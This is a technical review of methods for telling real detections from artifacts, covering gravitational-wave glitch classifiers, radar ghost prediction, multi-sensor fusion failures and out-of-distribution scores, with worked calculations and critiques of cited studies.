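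A test on 4,000 samples compared CoBiTS with a standard template search and an older type of network. A quarter of the samples contained both a merger and a glitch. All three methods did about equally well on mergers in quiet data. CoBiTS did much better than the other two when a blip glitch overlapped the merger, but across all cases combined, one of the other methods did better at some false-alarm rates.

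VanDyke and colleagues chart recall by mass and distance at a false-alarm probability below 1 in 1,000, but give no overall figure. CoBiTS matched or beat the template search in nearly all of the mass and distance groups. However, the researchers set the threshold using only 2,000 samples without mergers, so it depends on about two false alarms. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 280.

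In *SiGMa-Net II*, Narayan, More and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images of 24,000 simulated mergers and 4,000 real glitches of each of six types. Each image shows, side by side for the two LIGO detectors, how strongly the data match short bursts of different frequencies and lengths. At a false-alarm probability of 10%, the network found 83% of the mergers in the test set, and its AUROC was 0.93.

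If a detector records one glitch a minute, a classifier with a false-alarm probability of 10% lets through 144 glitches a day. At 0.1%, it would still let through about ten a week, while the third run detected only one or two real mergers a week. So neither classifier could run a search alone. Their developers intend CoBiTS to check candidates that a search has already found, and SiGMa-Net II to make searches more efficient.

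GSpyNetTree-O4 did this kind of checking throughout the fourth observing run. When a search reported a candidate, the system examined the surrounding data with one of three networks, chosen by the candidate's estimated mass, and warned of any glitches it found. On test data, the networks found 95% to 98% of the glitches and raised false warnings on 3% to 4% of the samples without a glitch. Álvarez-López and colleagues calculated these figures with a probability threshold of 50%. The system used a higher threshold in operation, so it probably missed more glitches and raised fewer false warnings.

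On 8 July 2023, for example, a search reported a probable merger of two black holes, and astronomers around the world received an alert. Noise should produce a signal that strong only about once in five months. GSpyNetTree-O4 gave a 98% probability that the Livingston data contained a blip at the same moment. Partly on this evidence, the collaboration withdrew the alert about 40 minutes after the search had found the candidate.

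CoBiTS was weakest on its lightest mergers, with chirp masses of 13 to 19 solar masses, when the other data contained scattered light. From 20 Hz, these mergers last about two seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds for the heaviest in the set. Their power is therefore spread over a longer time, and scattered light often lasts about as long. The low-mass network of GSpyNetTree-O4 had a similar difficulty and found nothing in 25% of the samples that contained only a simulated merger, compared with 9% among the heaviest mergers. These misses did little harm to its main task, because an overlooked merger does not cause a glitch warning.

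SiGMa-Net II had the most trouble with mergers that were both heavy and faint. Narayan and colleagues explain that four of their six glitch types are strongest in the same part of the image as heavy mergers. The mass at which a classifier fails seems to depend on both the physics and how the data are represented.

### Simulated mergers in real noise

All of these classifiers learned to recognise mergers mainly from simulations, because there are too few confirmed mergers to train on. Researchers calculate the signal and add it to real detector noise. If every simulated merger is added to the same recording and the glitches come from elsewhere, the network can learn to treat anything peculiar to that recording's noise as a sign of a merger.

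Narayan and colleagues' earlier classifier used a single 64-second recording as the noise for every merger. When they tried the same with their new classifier, it overfitted, learning details of the training set that did not carry over to other data. They replaced the recording with about 29 hours of noise from Hanford and 23 hours from Livingston.

Differences in processing can also reveal which class an example belongs to. To put the data on a common scale, Narayan and colleagues estimated the noise level at each frequency. They used a whole recording of up to 27 minutes for mergers, but only 16 seconds for glitches. A network might learn this difference instead of the signals. They also tested the network on 6,000 mergers simulated for a public competition, which they processed in the same way as the glitches. Accuracy was 82%, compared with 87% on their own test set. The network therefore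 can't have relied mainly on the difference in processing, though that difference may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

The predecessor of GSpyNetTree-O4 was trained on quiet noise from only a few days of the first two observing runs, and its performance depended strongly on the background. Even removing the 60 Hz hum of the power supply from the data lowered its accuracy on glitches from over 90% to about 75%, although the images looked almost unchanged to a person. For the new version, Álvarez-López and colleagues added more than 2,900 quiet ten-second segments from three detectors, including LIGO examples with and without the hum.

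Real mergers provide a better check. SiGMa-Net II correctly identified at least 80% of 75 confirmed mergers from the first three runs, close to the 83% it achieved on simulations. With so few events, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points lower, but there is no sign that the classifier's performance failed to carry over to real signals.

VanDyke and colleagues present three real mergers as examples. CoBiTS had trained only on data from Hanford, but it found both the merger and the overlapping scattered light in a recording from Livingston. It also recognised a merger of 33.5 solar masses, well below its training range. These results are encouraging, but recall can't be calculated from them without a count of successes and failures over all the real events tested. The simulated test is also easier than it might be, because its merger waveforms appeared in training, though with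 different noise, distances and sky positions. All of them came from pairs without spin that faced the detector directly, which also makes the test easier.

### Artifacts that nobody has labelled

A labelled class contains only artifacts that someone has already noticed. It can still help a classifier recognise new artifacts if they resemble the old ones. The three gravitational-wave studies tested this to different degrees.

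Álvarez-López and colleagues tested GSpyNetTree-O4 on about 30 examples of each Gravity Spy type that they had left out of training. The three networks recognised an average of at least 98% of the "extremely loud" glitches, which fill the image with power much as koi fish glitches do. They also recognised 96% to 100% of repeating blips, while the earlier version recognised 53% to 85%. Both types closely resemble glitches in the training set. The networks did poorly on some high-frequency types.

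When shown repeating blips, the classifiers often reported a blip or another known glitch, along with a merger that did not exist. This was a success for a system that warns of glitches, but a search that relied on the merger score would have raised a false alarm. Researchers who test a classifier on unfamiliar artifacts therefore need to report how often it detects a target as well as how often it detects an artifact.

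CoBiTS gave the opposite result on an extremely loud glitch. It failed to recognise the glitch, but it gave a merger a probability of at most about 12%, so it would not have raised a false alarm. It correctly identified a tomte, another type missing from its training data. Two artifacts are very little evidence, however. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate on new types could be as high as 78%, even if the two were a random sample.

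Narayan and colleagues conclude that SiGMa-Net II is very robust to new glitch types, because its AUROC hardly changed when these were added to a test set. But 258 of the 405 glitches in the larger set belonged to the six familiar types. If the AUROC for the other 147 had been 0.055 lower than for the familiar types, the overall figure would have fallen by only 0.02. A separate score for the new types would have been more convincing.

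Narayan and colleagues' classifier did worse even on familiar types of glitch when the test glitches came from candidates reported by search programs. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to about 0.825. The AUROC stayed close to 0.93 when they replaced the simulated mergers with real ones but chose the glitches at random, so the drop was due to the glitches. They suggest that search programs detect fundamentally different glitches from those in Gravity Spy. A simpler explanation is that a search program reports only the glitches that match a merger template, and these are the hardest to reject. They also matter most in operation, which is a good reason to train on them, as Mobilia and Guidi did. However, labels are scarce, and Narayan and colleagues could find them for only about 450 of 9,566 candidates.

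Adding a class for "anything else" does not solve the problem. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) explains that a network treats such a class like any other and learns the features shared by the leftover examples in its training set. Nothing in that training teaches it to assign a new kind of glitch to the class. Synthetic glitches have a similar limit. GlitchGAN, the generator in *Time-Domain Synthesis of Gravitational-Wave Detector Glitches using Class-Conditional Derivative Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), learned from strong, confidently classified examples of seven known types. It can supply more glitches of those types, but they do little to help a classifier handle an eighth.

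New types of glitch can be common. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) reports that researchers identified two new types in the third observing run, fast scattering and low-frequency blips. After they retrained Gravity Spy to recognise them, the two types made up about 27% and 8% of the glitches at Livingston, so the classifier had previously had no correct label for roughly a third of the glitches it received there.

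Retraining also takes time. Low-frequency lines became the most common glitch during the test period that began on 26 April 2023, four weeks before the fourth run. Álvarez-López and colleagues added them to GSpyNetTree-O4 as a new class but did not manage to prepare examples in which they overlapped with mergers. In the tests, the networks misclassified 14% to 18% of these glitches as clean data.

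## Checking a detection against physics, time and other sensors

Besides retraining a classifier, engineers can check its detections against information it lacks, such as the position of a wall, earlier measurements or the output of another sensor. Some of these checks need no examples of artifacts, so they can catch kinds that nobody has labelled. But they rely on assumptions, such as that a wall is flat or that two sensors fail independently, and they miss artifacts when those assumptions are wrong.

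### Predicting the position of a ghost

If the software has the position of a flat wall, it can calculate where each object's ghosts should appear. In the earlier example of a pedestrian beside a wall, her third-order type-2 ghost should appear 3 m behind the wall, with a radial speed of 1.29 m/s. The software can mark a detection that matches both predictions as a probable ghost, however closely it resembles a person.

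The prediction's accuracy depends on how accurately the software locates the wall. If it places the wall 10 cm too far away, the predicted ghost moves by 20 cm, and an error of 1° in the wall's angle moves it by about another 20 cm. The software therefore has to accept detections near the predicted position as ghosts. If two people are walking side by side with a reflecting guard rail between them, it may discard one of them as the other's ghost.

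A car may not have an accurate map of the surfaces around it. *PRED-RAG* (Karlsson and Kindlund, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes a program that finds the reflecting surface from the radar data. The program treats each tracked object as a possible ghost. A ghost appears in the direction of the signal's last reflection, so every closer detection in that direction is a possible reflection point. Because the angle of the surface there is unknown, the program tries all angles, calculates where the other reflecting object would have to be for each, and searches those positions for a tracked object. Guard rails and posts return weak echoes that may be missing from a scan, so the program also predicts where each stationary detection will be over the next four scans.

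When the program finds a match, it calculates the radial speed that the ghost should have and compares this with the measured speed. If the difference is x, the probability that the object is a ghost is

P = t(x) / (t(x) + u(x))

where t and u are exponential curves fitted to the differences for actual ghosts and for chance matches. This is Bayes' rule with the two assumed to be equally common.

Karlsson and Kindlund tested the program on 12 simulated traffic scenarios. For moving objects within 50 m ahead and 14 m to either side, it classified 94.4% correctly, compared with 39.3% for an earlier algorithm by Longman and colleagues. On four simpler scenarios, both methods classified all such objects correctly, so the program's advantage depends heavily on the scenarios chosen.

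The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 63% of the moving objects in the harder test were ghosts, and that the program rejected about 6% of the real ones. If only 10% of the objects on a road were ghosts and the error rates stayed the same, more than a third of the objects it rejected would be real. The thesis doesn't mention keeping any test scenarios out of the tuning, so the error rates may be higher in new scenarios.

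The simulation was also favourable because multipath was the only source of error in the radar data, and because Karlsson and Kindlund left out cases in which the tracker had found only the ghost or only the real object. The method therefore does not address ghosts whose real counterparts are hidden from the radar, a situation that Kraus and colleagues found can happen.

The program relied mostly on the geometric search. In most categories of match, the speed comparison was so uninformative that the best threshold accepted or rejected every candidate. The program did badly in a slow queue of cars, and when two real cars drove at the same speed on either side of a guard rail, a case like that of the two pedestrians above. Karlsson and Kindlund expect the speed comparison to work better on real roads, where speeds vary more.

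### Persistence and motion

Suppose a tracker confirms an object only after detections in at least three of four scans. If noise crosses the threshold at a given place in 1% of scans, and crossings are independent from scan to scan, it passes this test only about 4 times in a million. An object that the radar detects in 90% of scans passes 95% of the time. A ghost that appears in 90% of scans passes just as often, because the wall that causes it is still there in the next scan.

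Waiting for more scans also delays the decision. Four scans span 0.15 seconds for a radar that scans 20 times a second, but 30 seconds for a DSP satellite that sweeps every ten seconds.

The tracker also tests whether successive detections fit a plausible motion. It predicts the next position from the estimated position and velocity, and accepts a new detection only if it is close enough to the prediction. It can also compare the measured radial speed with the rate at which the range changes. These checks work well against artifacts that jump about, such as crosstalk between unsynchronised lidars.

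The third-order type-2 ghost of a moving object can pass all of these checks, because a real object at the mirror image would produce the same measurements in every scan. Second-order ghosts move slightly differently from the object, but still plausibly. In the example, the type-1 ghost speeds up from 1.39 m/s to 1.49 m/s over the 13 seconds it takes the pedestrian to go from 10 m to 30 m away. A real pedestrian could easily speed up by that much in that time.

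Karlsson and Kindlund describe an earlier method that compares the direction a vehicle's outline points with the direction it moves. A flat mirror reflects both directions together, so a third-order type-2 ghost should pass this test too. A real vehicle may fail it if the radar detects only a few scattered points on the body.

A longer track helps distinguish a ghost from a real pedestrian if the reflecting surface changes. The ghost vanishes where the wall ends, while a real pedestrian would keep walking, and a curved surface can make a ghost change speed abruptly. However, the car may already have braked before these signs appear.

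### Testing the waveform

Gravitational-wave researchers can check a candidate in more detail, because theory predicts the whole waveform of a merger. A search first computes ρ, the strength of the match between the data and a template. The chi-squared test then checks whether the match comes from the right frequencies. It divides the template into n frequency bands, chosen so that a real merger should contribute equally to each, and computes

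χ² = n Σ |ρᵢ − ρ/n|²

where ρᵢ is the contribution from band i. Each contribution has two components, for the two phases of the wave, so with 16 bands χ² averages 2 × 16 − 2 = 30 for a merger in ordinary noise.

Suppose a glitch matches a template with ρ = 10, but the whole match comes from four of the 16 bands. Each of those contributes 2.5 instead of the expected 0.625, and the other 12 contribute nothing. The formula gives χ² = 300, and ordinary noise adds about 30, for a total 11 times the average for a merger. The search then lowers the candidate's rank. In the formula that Ghosh and colleagues use, the new strength is

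ρ / [(1 + c³)/2]^(1/6)

where c is χ² divided by its average. With c = 11, the glitch falls from 10 to 3.4. A merger with average χ² keeps its full strength.

The test is less effective when a short glitch resembles a heavy merger across many bands. Ghosh and colleagues therefore developed a test that also measures how closely a candidate resembles known glitches, using the three basic waveforms they had extracted from 100 real glitches of each class. In one example, a simulated merger matched a merger template with a strength of 14.7 and the blip waveforms with a strength of 8.2. A real blip matched a merger template almost as well, at 13.1, but matched the blip waveforms much better, at 23.

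Mergers and glitches share some features, so the test first subtracts from the glitch waveforms whatever they share with the best-matching merger template. It then measures how strongly the data match what remains. A merger that fits its template should match the remainder only as well as random noise would, while a glitch should still match it strongly.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 glitches from Hanford and on simulated mergers of black holes of 20 to 70 solar masses each. The new test separated glitches from mergers better than the 16-band test did. It did about as well as an earlier test that models glitches as sine-Gaussians, waves that swell and fade under a bell-shaped curve, so using real glitches brought no clear gain over a simple formula for these four classes. It may help with glitches that no simple formula describes, but the experiment did not include any.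 All the test glitches also came from the same detector and the same half of an observing run as the 100 glitches per class used to define the waveforms.

Waveform tests can also reject a real merger if its waveform differs from every template, and a louder signal produces a larger mismatch.

### Modelling a signal and a glitch together

When data may contain both a merger and a glitch, joint inference models them as

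d(t) = s(t) + g(t) + n(t)

where s is the signal, g the glitch and n ordinary noise, and estimates the signal and the glitch together. Malz and Veitch used 1,785 blips from the first observing run to build a glitch model with 12 parameters, plus adjustments for time and strength. A normalising flow, a network that learns a probability distribution, learned which combinations of parameters occur in real blips.

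They compared possible explanations by their Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data. Each probability is an average over the values that the model's parameters might take. Adding a glitch to the model can improve the fit, but the average then includes glitches that fit the data badly, which lower it. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, so it still has to be combined with the base rates of signals and glitches.

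The glitch model explained the data better than noise alone for 785 of 786 blips from the third observing run. It was also wrongly favored over noise for 7 of 849 stretches of data without a glitch. Malz and Veitch then added simulated mergers to 25 stretches that contained blips. The model with both a signal and a glitch explained the data best in 21 cases. In the other four, where the glitches were faint, the signal-only model did slightly better.

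The joint model also improved the estimates of the merger's properties, such as its distance and position in the sky. In the blip tests, the average error for some properties fell from as much as 17 times the stated uncertainty to about equal to it, roughly what chance alone would produce. This is a considerable advantage over discarding the data.

Like labelled classes, the model works best for the types of glitch it was built on. Malz and Veitch also applied the blip model to mergers that overlapped with tomtes, another type of glitch, and it was preferred to the signal-only model in only 3 of 20 cases. Removing the fitted glitch still reduced the errors in the merger's estimated properties.

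### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can provide evidence that no analysis of the first can. Malz and Veitch describe a program that subtracts glitches from the main gravitational-wave data using an auxiliary sensor, which records the disturbance independently. Agreement between two main detectors, by contrast, is evidence that a signal is real.

The LIGO detectors are about 3,000 km apart and gravitational waves travel at the speed of light, so a wave's arrival times at the two must differ by no more than 10 milliseconds. At the blip rates of the first part of the fourth observing run, independent blips at Hanford and Livingston will coincide this closely about once in 19 years. If each detector records one glitch of any kind a minute, such a coincidence happens about every 50 hours. Searches also require consistent waveforms, and researchers measure the rate of chance coincidences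 by shifting one detector's data in time.

Satellites that view the same scene from different angles can help identify a reflection because mirror-like reflection is directional. A perfect flat mirror would reflect the half-degree disc of the sun into a beam about 370 km wide at a distance of 39,700 km. Real clouds spread the light more, but another satellite thousands of kilometres away would usually receive much less of it. According to Forden's Arms Control Wonk post, at least three American satellites could view the 2006 launch from California.

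Two satellites can also locate a missile from their lines of sight, which must meet at one point if both see the same missile. If two different clouds reflected sunlight to the satellites, the lines would usually not meet. A fire or a harmless rocket would still pass this test.

On the road, the most useful second sensor is one that reflecting surfaces affect differently from the first. A plastered wall can produce a radar ghost of a pedestrian, but it scatters light, so a camera or lidar would detect only the wall in that direction. The system still has to interpret the disagreement correctly, because fog can also prevent a camera from detecting a real pedestrian whom the radar has found.

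### When sensors fail together

Suppose each of two sensors raises a false alarm in 1 look out of 1,000, and the system acts only if both do. If the false alarms are independent, the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both at once. The joint probability becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000509

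or about 1 in 20,000. At 20 looks a second, this changes the rate from one false alarm every 14 hours to nearly four an hour. The shared cause accounts for 98% of them, although it is behind only 5% of each sensor's own false alarms.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly reduce joint false alarms, because the shared causes alone would still produce them at a rate of 1 in 20,000. Removing half of the shared causes would nearly halve the joint false-alarm rate.

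A low sun can dazzle a camera and add false points to a lidar's data at the same moment. A flat glass front can reflect visible light, laser pulses and radio waves, so a pair of cameras, a lidar and a radar can all detect a pedestrian's mirror image at the same position. Their agreement would make the false detection more convincing. Sensors that work perfectly can also agree on a false detection if they share software, clocks or calibration, or if their classifiers were trained on the same wrong labels.

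Deliberate deception can also undermine the independence of sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that combining a camera with radar does not automatically make a system robust to such deception.

The 5% in this example is an assumption, and the true share is hard to measure because joint false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, 60,000 independent looks without a joint false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 20,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 would take three million such looks. Successive looks at the same glass wall are not independent, so the test would also need many different places and conditions.

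Requiring two sensors to agree also increases misses. If each sensor independently detects 95% of real targets, only about 90% of targets will be detected by both. Accepting a detection from either sensor would raise recall to 99.75%, but it would also nearly double the false-alarm rate of a single sensor.

### When one sensor is corrupted

Many experimental driving systems detect objects by combining camera and lidar data inside one neural network, rather than comparing finished detections from each sensor. Combining the data usually improves accuracy when both sensors work, but bad data from one can spoil the evidence from the other.

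In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured this with simulated faults on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The table gives average precision in per cent, averaged over object classes. The fused detector is BEVFusion-MIT, a widely used design, and the last column shows results for their modified version of it.

| Condition | Fused detector | Single sensor | Modified fused detector |
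|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors healthy | 66.9 | 56.3 (lidar) | 68.3 |
| No lidar data | 0.0 | 32.6 (cameras) | 32.8 |
| Lidar covers only part of its usual view | 20.2 | 32.6 (cameras) | 41.1 |
| No camera images | 56.2 | 56.3 (lidar) | 63.6 |
| Most severe night setting, lidar unaffected | 62.1 | 56.3 (lidar) | 63.6 |
| Second most severe snow setting, both sensors affected | 7.0 | 11.9 (lidar) | 12.1 |

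Without lidar data, the fused detector found practically nothing, although its cameras still worked and a camera-only detector scored 32.6. Six other fusion designs scored at most 0.1. When the lidar's view was restricted, the fused detector still did worse than the camera-only detector, despite having more information. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training, during which the network comes to rely on the lidar's precise distances and does not learn to detect objects well without them.

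The fused detector performed much better with faulty cameras. In the night test it scored higher than a lidar-only detector, so fusion with a corrupted sensor is not always worse than the healthy sensor alone. The comparison is rough because the lidar-only detector is a smaller network of a different design. In the snow test, which degraded the images and also added false lidar points, fusion again did worse than the lidar-only detector.

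Zhang and colleagues added a way to process the camera images without relying on lidar. They trained this part first, then trained the whole network with one sensor missing from half of the examples. Training the original design with missing sensors raised its score without lidar only to 12.1 and lowered its score with both sensors working to 56.1.

Other designs also avoid the collapse. *CMT*, a fusion detector in the same comparison, scored 37.8 without lidar. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) combines cameras, lidar and radar, and in its examples of lidar damage the system still detected every object using cameras and radar. But there seems to be some trade-off. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), the new design did best with both sensors and with lidar alone, but an older one did best with cameras alone. *MambaFusion* (2026) also suggests that lidar compensates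 for degraded images better than cameras compensate for degraded lidar.

A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong data may be harder to handle than one that stops. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, tested detectors under 20 kinds of simulated corruption, with all sensors still connected. In one detector that combines camera and lidar data, lidar crosstalk lowered average precision for cars only from 85.9% to 85.8%, but snow lowered it to 34.6%. Adding small networks to correct the camera and lidar features before fusion recovered only part of the loss in snow, raising the score to 54.7%, and did not lower accuracy on clean data.

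These experiments provide less evidence about ghosts than about degraded data in general. Average precision falls both when a detector misses objects and when it reports false ones, so the scores do not show how often one healthy sensor prevented a false alarm from the other. Some tests also exclude errors that reach both sensors from a shared cause. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026), for example, corrupts either the cameras or the lidar in its single-sensor tests and keeps the other clean. Testing the effect of a glass wall that produces the same false pedestrian in both would require labelled ghosts in the data from each sensor.

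## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Adding artifacts to the training data prepares a classifier only for the kinds that someone has collected. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are meant to catch the rest. Each score measures, more or less indirectly, how closely an input resembles the training data, and the system rejects any input whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Most OOD scores need no examples of artifacts, but the system misses artifacts that resemble the training data and rejects real targets that differ from it.

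### Four common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the class the classifier prefers:

MSP = maxₖ e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw class scores, or logits. A classifier should have low confidence on an input unlike anything in its training data, but extrapolation and learned shortcuts often produce high confidence instead.

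The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

S = log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

S is close to the largest logit when one class leads clearly. Training raises the logit of the correct class, so a familiar input should produce at least one large logit and therefore a high S. The energy is −S, so familiar inputs should have low energy. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the earlier pairs of scores, (2, −3) and (−40, −45), but S is 2.007 for the first pair and −39.993 for the second.

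Two other scores use the network's features, the numbers it computes in the layers before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features h lie from the average features μ of the nearest class:

D² = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies in the training data and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, D² is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by that feature's variance. A difference of 6 adds 36 to D² if the feature has a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 6. Differences that are common among training examples therefore add little to D². The formula works best if the features of each class form a roughly elliptical cloud.

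Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It is the distance from h to the k-th closest training example:

R = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 10, an input scores as familiar only if at least ten training examples lie close to it, so a single mislabelled artifact in the training data cannot make similar artifacts look normal. The system has to store the features of the training examples and search them for every new input.

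### Two inputs with the same logits

Suppose that an artifact and a real pedestrian both produce a logit of 8 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "vehicle". The maximum softmax probability is 1/(1 + e^(−7)) = 0.9991 for both, and S is log(e⁸ + e¹) = 8.0009 for both. No threshold on either score, or on any other score computed only from the logits, can reject the artifact and keep the pedestrian. *CORE* (2026), a paper on a newer OOD score, also points out this limitation.

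The features may still differ, because a network usually has many more features than classes. Suppose it has three features. The first equals the pedestrian logit, the second equals the vehicle logit, and the third affects neither. The pedestrian's features could then be (8, 1, 0) and the artifact's (8, 1, 6). If pedestrians in the training data average (8, 1, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, D² is 0 for the pedestrian and 36 for the artifact. If the third feature instead has a standard deviation of 6 among those pedestrians, D² for the artifact is only 1. If the artifact's third feature is 0, like the pedestrian's, none of the four scores can distinguish the two.

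The features did help identify the skin photographs with rulers. With one type of network, softmax confidence was close to chance and energy did no better, but Anthony and Kamnitsas got an AUROC of 0.77 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.81 with a version that combines several layers.

But Mahalanobis distance was worse than maximum softmax probability at identifying wrong diagnoses. Across Anthony and Kamnitsas's skin and ultrasound tests, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for softmax probability. An image can look unusual and still be easy to diagnose. They therefore suggest rejecting images first by Mahalanobis distance and then by softmax probability. In their tests, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer depended on an artifact, but the combined method rejected more images than either score alone.

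Detection performance also depends on the type of network. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, scores based on features lost the most performance when the researchers replaced convolutional networks with transformers, a newer design.

### Reconstruction and density models

Developers can also train a separate model on ordinary data alone. A reconstruction model compresses an input, or adds noise to it, and then tries to restore the original. The OOD score is the error

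‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the input and x̂ the reconstruction. A model that has learned only ordinary images should restore an unfamiliar one badly. This fails when the model has learned to restore edges and shading in general, since it may then reproduce a reflected pedestrian as accurately as a real one.

Reconstruction can also be slow. Anthony and colleagues measured 4.8 seconds per image for a method that reconstructs each image 100 times with a diffusion model, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Mahalanobis distance. A radar that scans 20 times a second would complete more than 90 scans in 4.8 seconds.

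A density model estimates p(x), which is how probable inputs near x are in the training distribution, and the system rejects inputs with low density. This score can be badly misleading. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with one measurement. In-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and out-of-distribution (OOD) values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model gives −2 and 2 the same score. Yet if the two sources are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to be OOD as in-distribution, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be in-distribution as OOD. A model wrongly centred far to the left would detect OOD values better, because its density falls as the value rises.

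Density also depends on the units. Suppose echo strengths in the training data are spread evenly between 1 and 100, so every strength has the same density. If an engineer converts the data to decibels, a logarithmic scale, the density at 100 becomes 100 times the density at 1. A density threshold would now reject faint echoes first, even though the conversion added no information about which echoes are artifacts.

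When inputs consist of many measurements, the input with the highest density may practically never occur. Suppose that each of 1,000 pixels varies independently around the same mid-grey, following a bell curve. A uniform mid-grey image has about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density of a typical image, but it almost never occurs because there are vastly more ways for an image to be grainy. A density model could therefore rate a blank frame from a covered lens as more normal than any real image.

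These problems also appear in experiments. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a density model of image features, it became steadily better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Larger density models that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at rejecting photographs of other things. Earlier work cited by Anthony and colleagues found that such models can also fail when the background dominates an image's simplest statistics.

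### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Anthony and colleagues found that an artifact was usually easier to detect the more its colour resembled the target's, although one might expect the resemblance to make it harder. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people who were counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

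Anthony and colleagues compared 40 out-of-distribution detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, using three types of network. In the largest tests, which used photographs of skin, they trained networks on images without artifacts to classify lesions as malignant or benign, then tested whether each method could identify images that contained ink marks or colour charts. They sorted the artifacts by how close their average colour was to the reddish brown of a lesion, counting red, orange and yellow as similar, and green, blue, purple, black, white and grey as dissimilar.

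In their main example, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. They don't specify whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. The table gives AUROCs for the broader colour groups, measured with ResNet-18 networks.

| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Charts similar to lesions | Charts unlike lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
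| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Across the skin benchmarks, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the artifact's colour was unlike a lesion's, while methods based on the classifier's output lost 1.5. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than maximum softmax probability for ink that was not red, but better for rulers. So the better score depends on the artifact, which developers may not know in advance. The ink that was harder to detect also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black.

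Red charts might differ from black ones in more than colour, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture. Turning the lesion-like charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Both changes were small but in the expected direction. For nearest-neighbour distance, turning charts black lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.86, but giving them the colour of a lesion also lowered it slightly, to 0.89.

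Anthony and colleagues tested classifiers that looked for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where hearts appear bright. The artifacts were small squares of varying brightness. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by about 6% in AUROC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect, by about 4%. This is probably their best evidence that the region of interest, here the heart, matters, because the squares did not change.

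Some of the other evidence is limited. Only 22 images contained red ink and no other colour, and the two industrial benchmarks, photographs of pills and metal nuts, had 18 and 16 images with ink. The blue and black inks on the nuts are almost equally far from the colour of the metal, and the paper labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in others. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best settings separately for each type of artifact, which a developer could not do for an unknown type. With features from some other layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

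### The proposed cause and two remedies

Anthony and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because colour varies a lot in the training data. They split the network's features into independent directions and measured how much the training images varied along each. Directions with more variation tended to be better at separating lesion-coloured artifacts from other artifacts, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so a big change in colour along such a direction adds little to the distance, as with the artifact's third feature in the example, which had a standard deviation of 6.

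This probably explains only part of the effect. Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance doesn't divide by variance, yet it lost slightly more on average than the Mahalanobis distance, 8.2 points compared with 7.3. The five methods that trained a separate model also lost 6.8 points on average, though their results varied widely. Those losses are hard to attribute to what the lesion classifier had learned, except for one method that used the classifier's features.

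Their first remedy was to randomly change the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. With small changes, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose to 0.86 for red ink and 0.71 for other ink, but the gap remained. Detection by maximum softmax probability got worse for red ink and better for other ink. Larger changes lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 percentage points.

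Removing the colour-sensitive directions worked better. Anthony and colleagues used the colour charts to find the five directions that best separated the two colour groups, then removed those directions before computing the distance for ink. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance hardly changed for red ink (0.770 to 0.775) but rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for the other colours. This added about two milliseconds of computation per image. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered both AUROCs below 0.6, and one of the other methods got worse for both groups even with five removed.

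The improvement carried over from charts to ink, but developers still needed labelled artifacts in several colours to find the directions. They could not use this remedy for an artifact that differs from the training data in a way nobody has thought to test.

### Colour and correlation with a class

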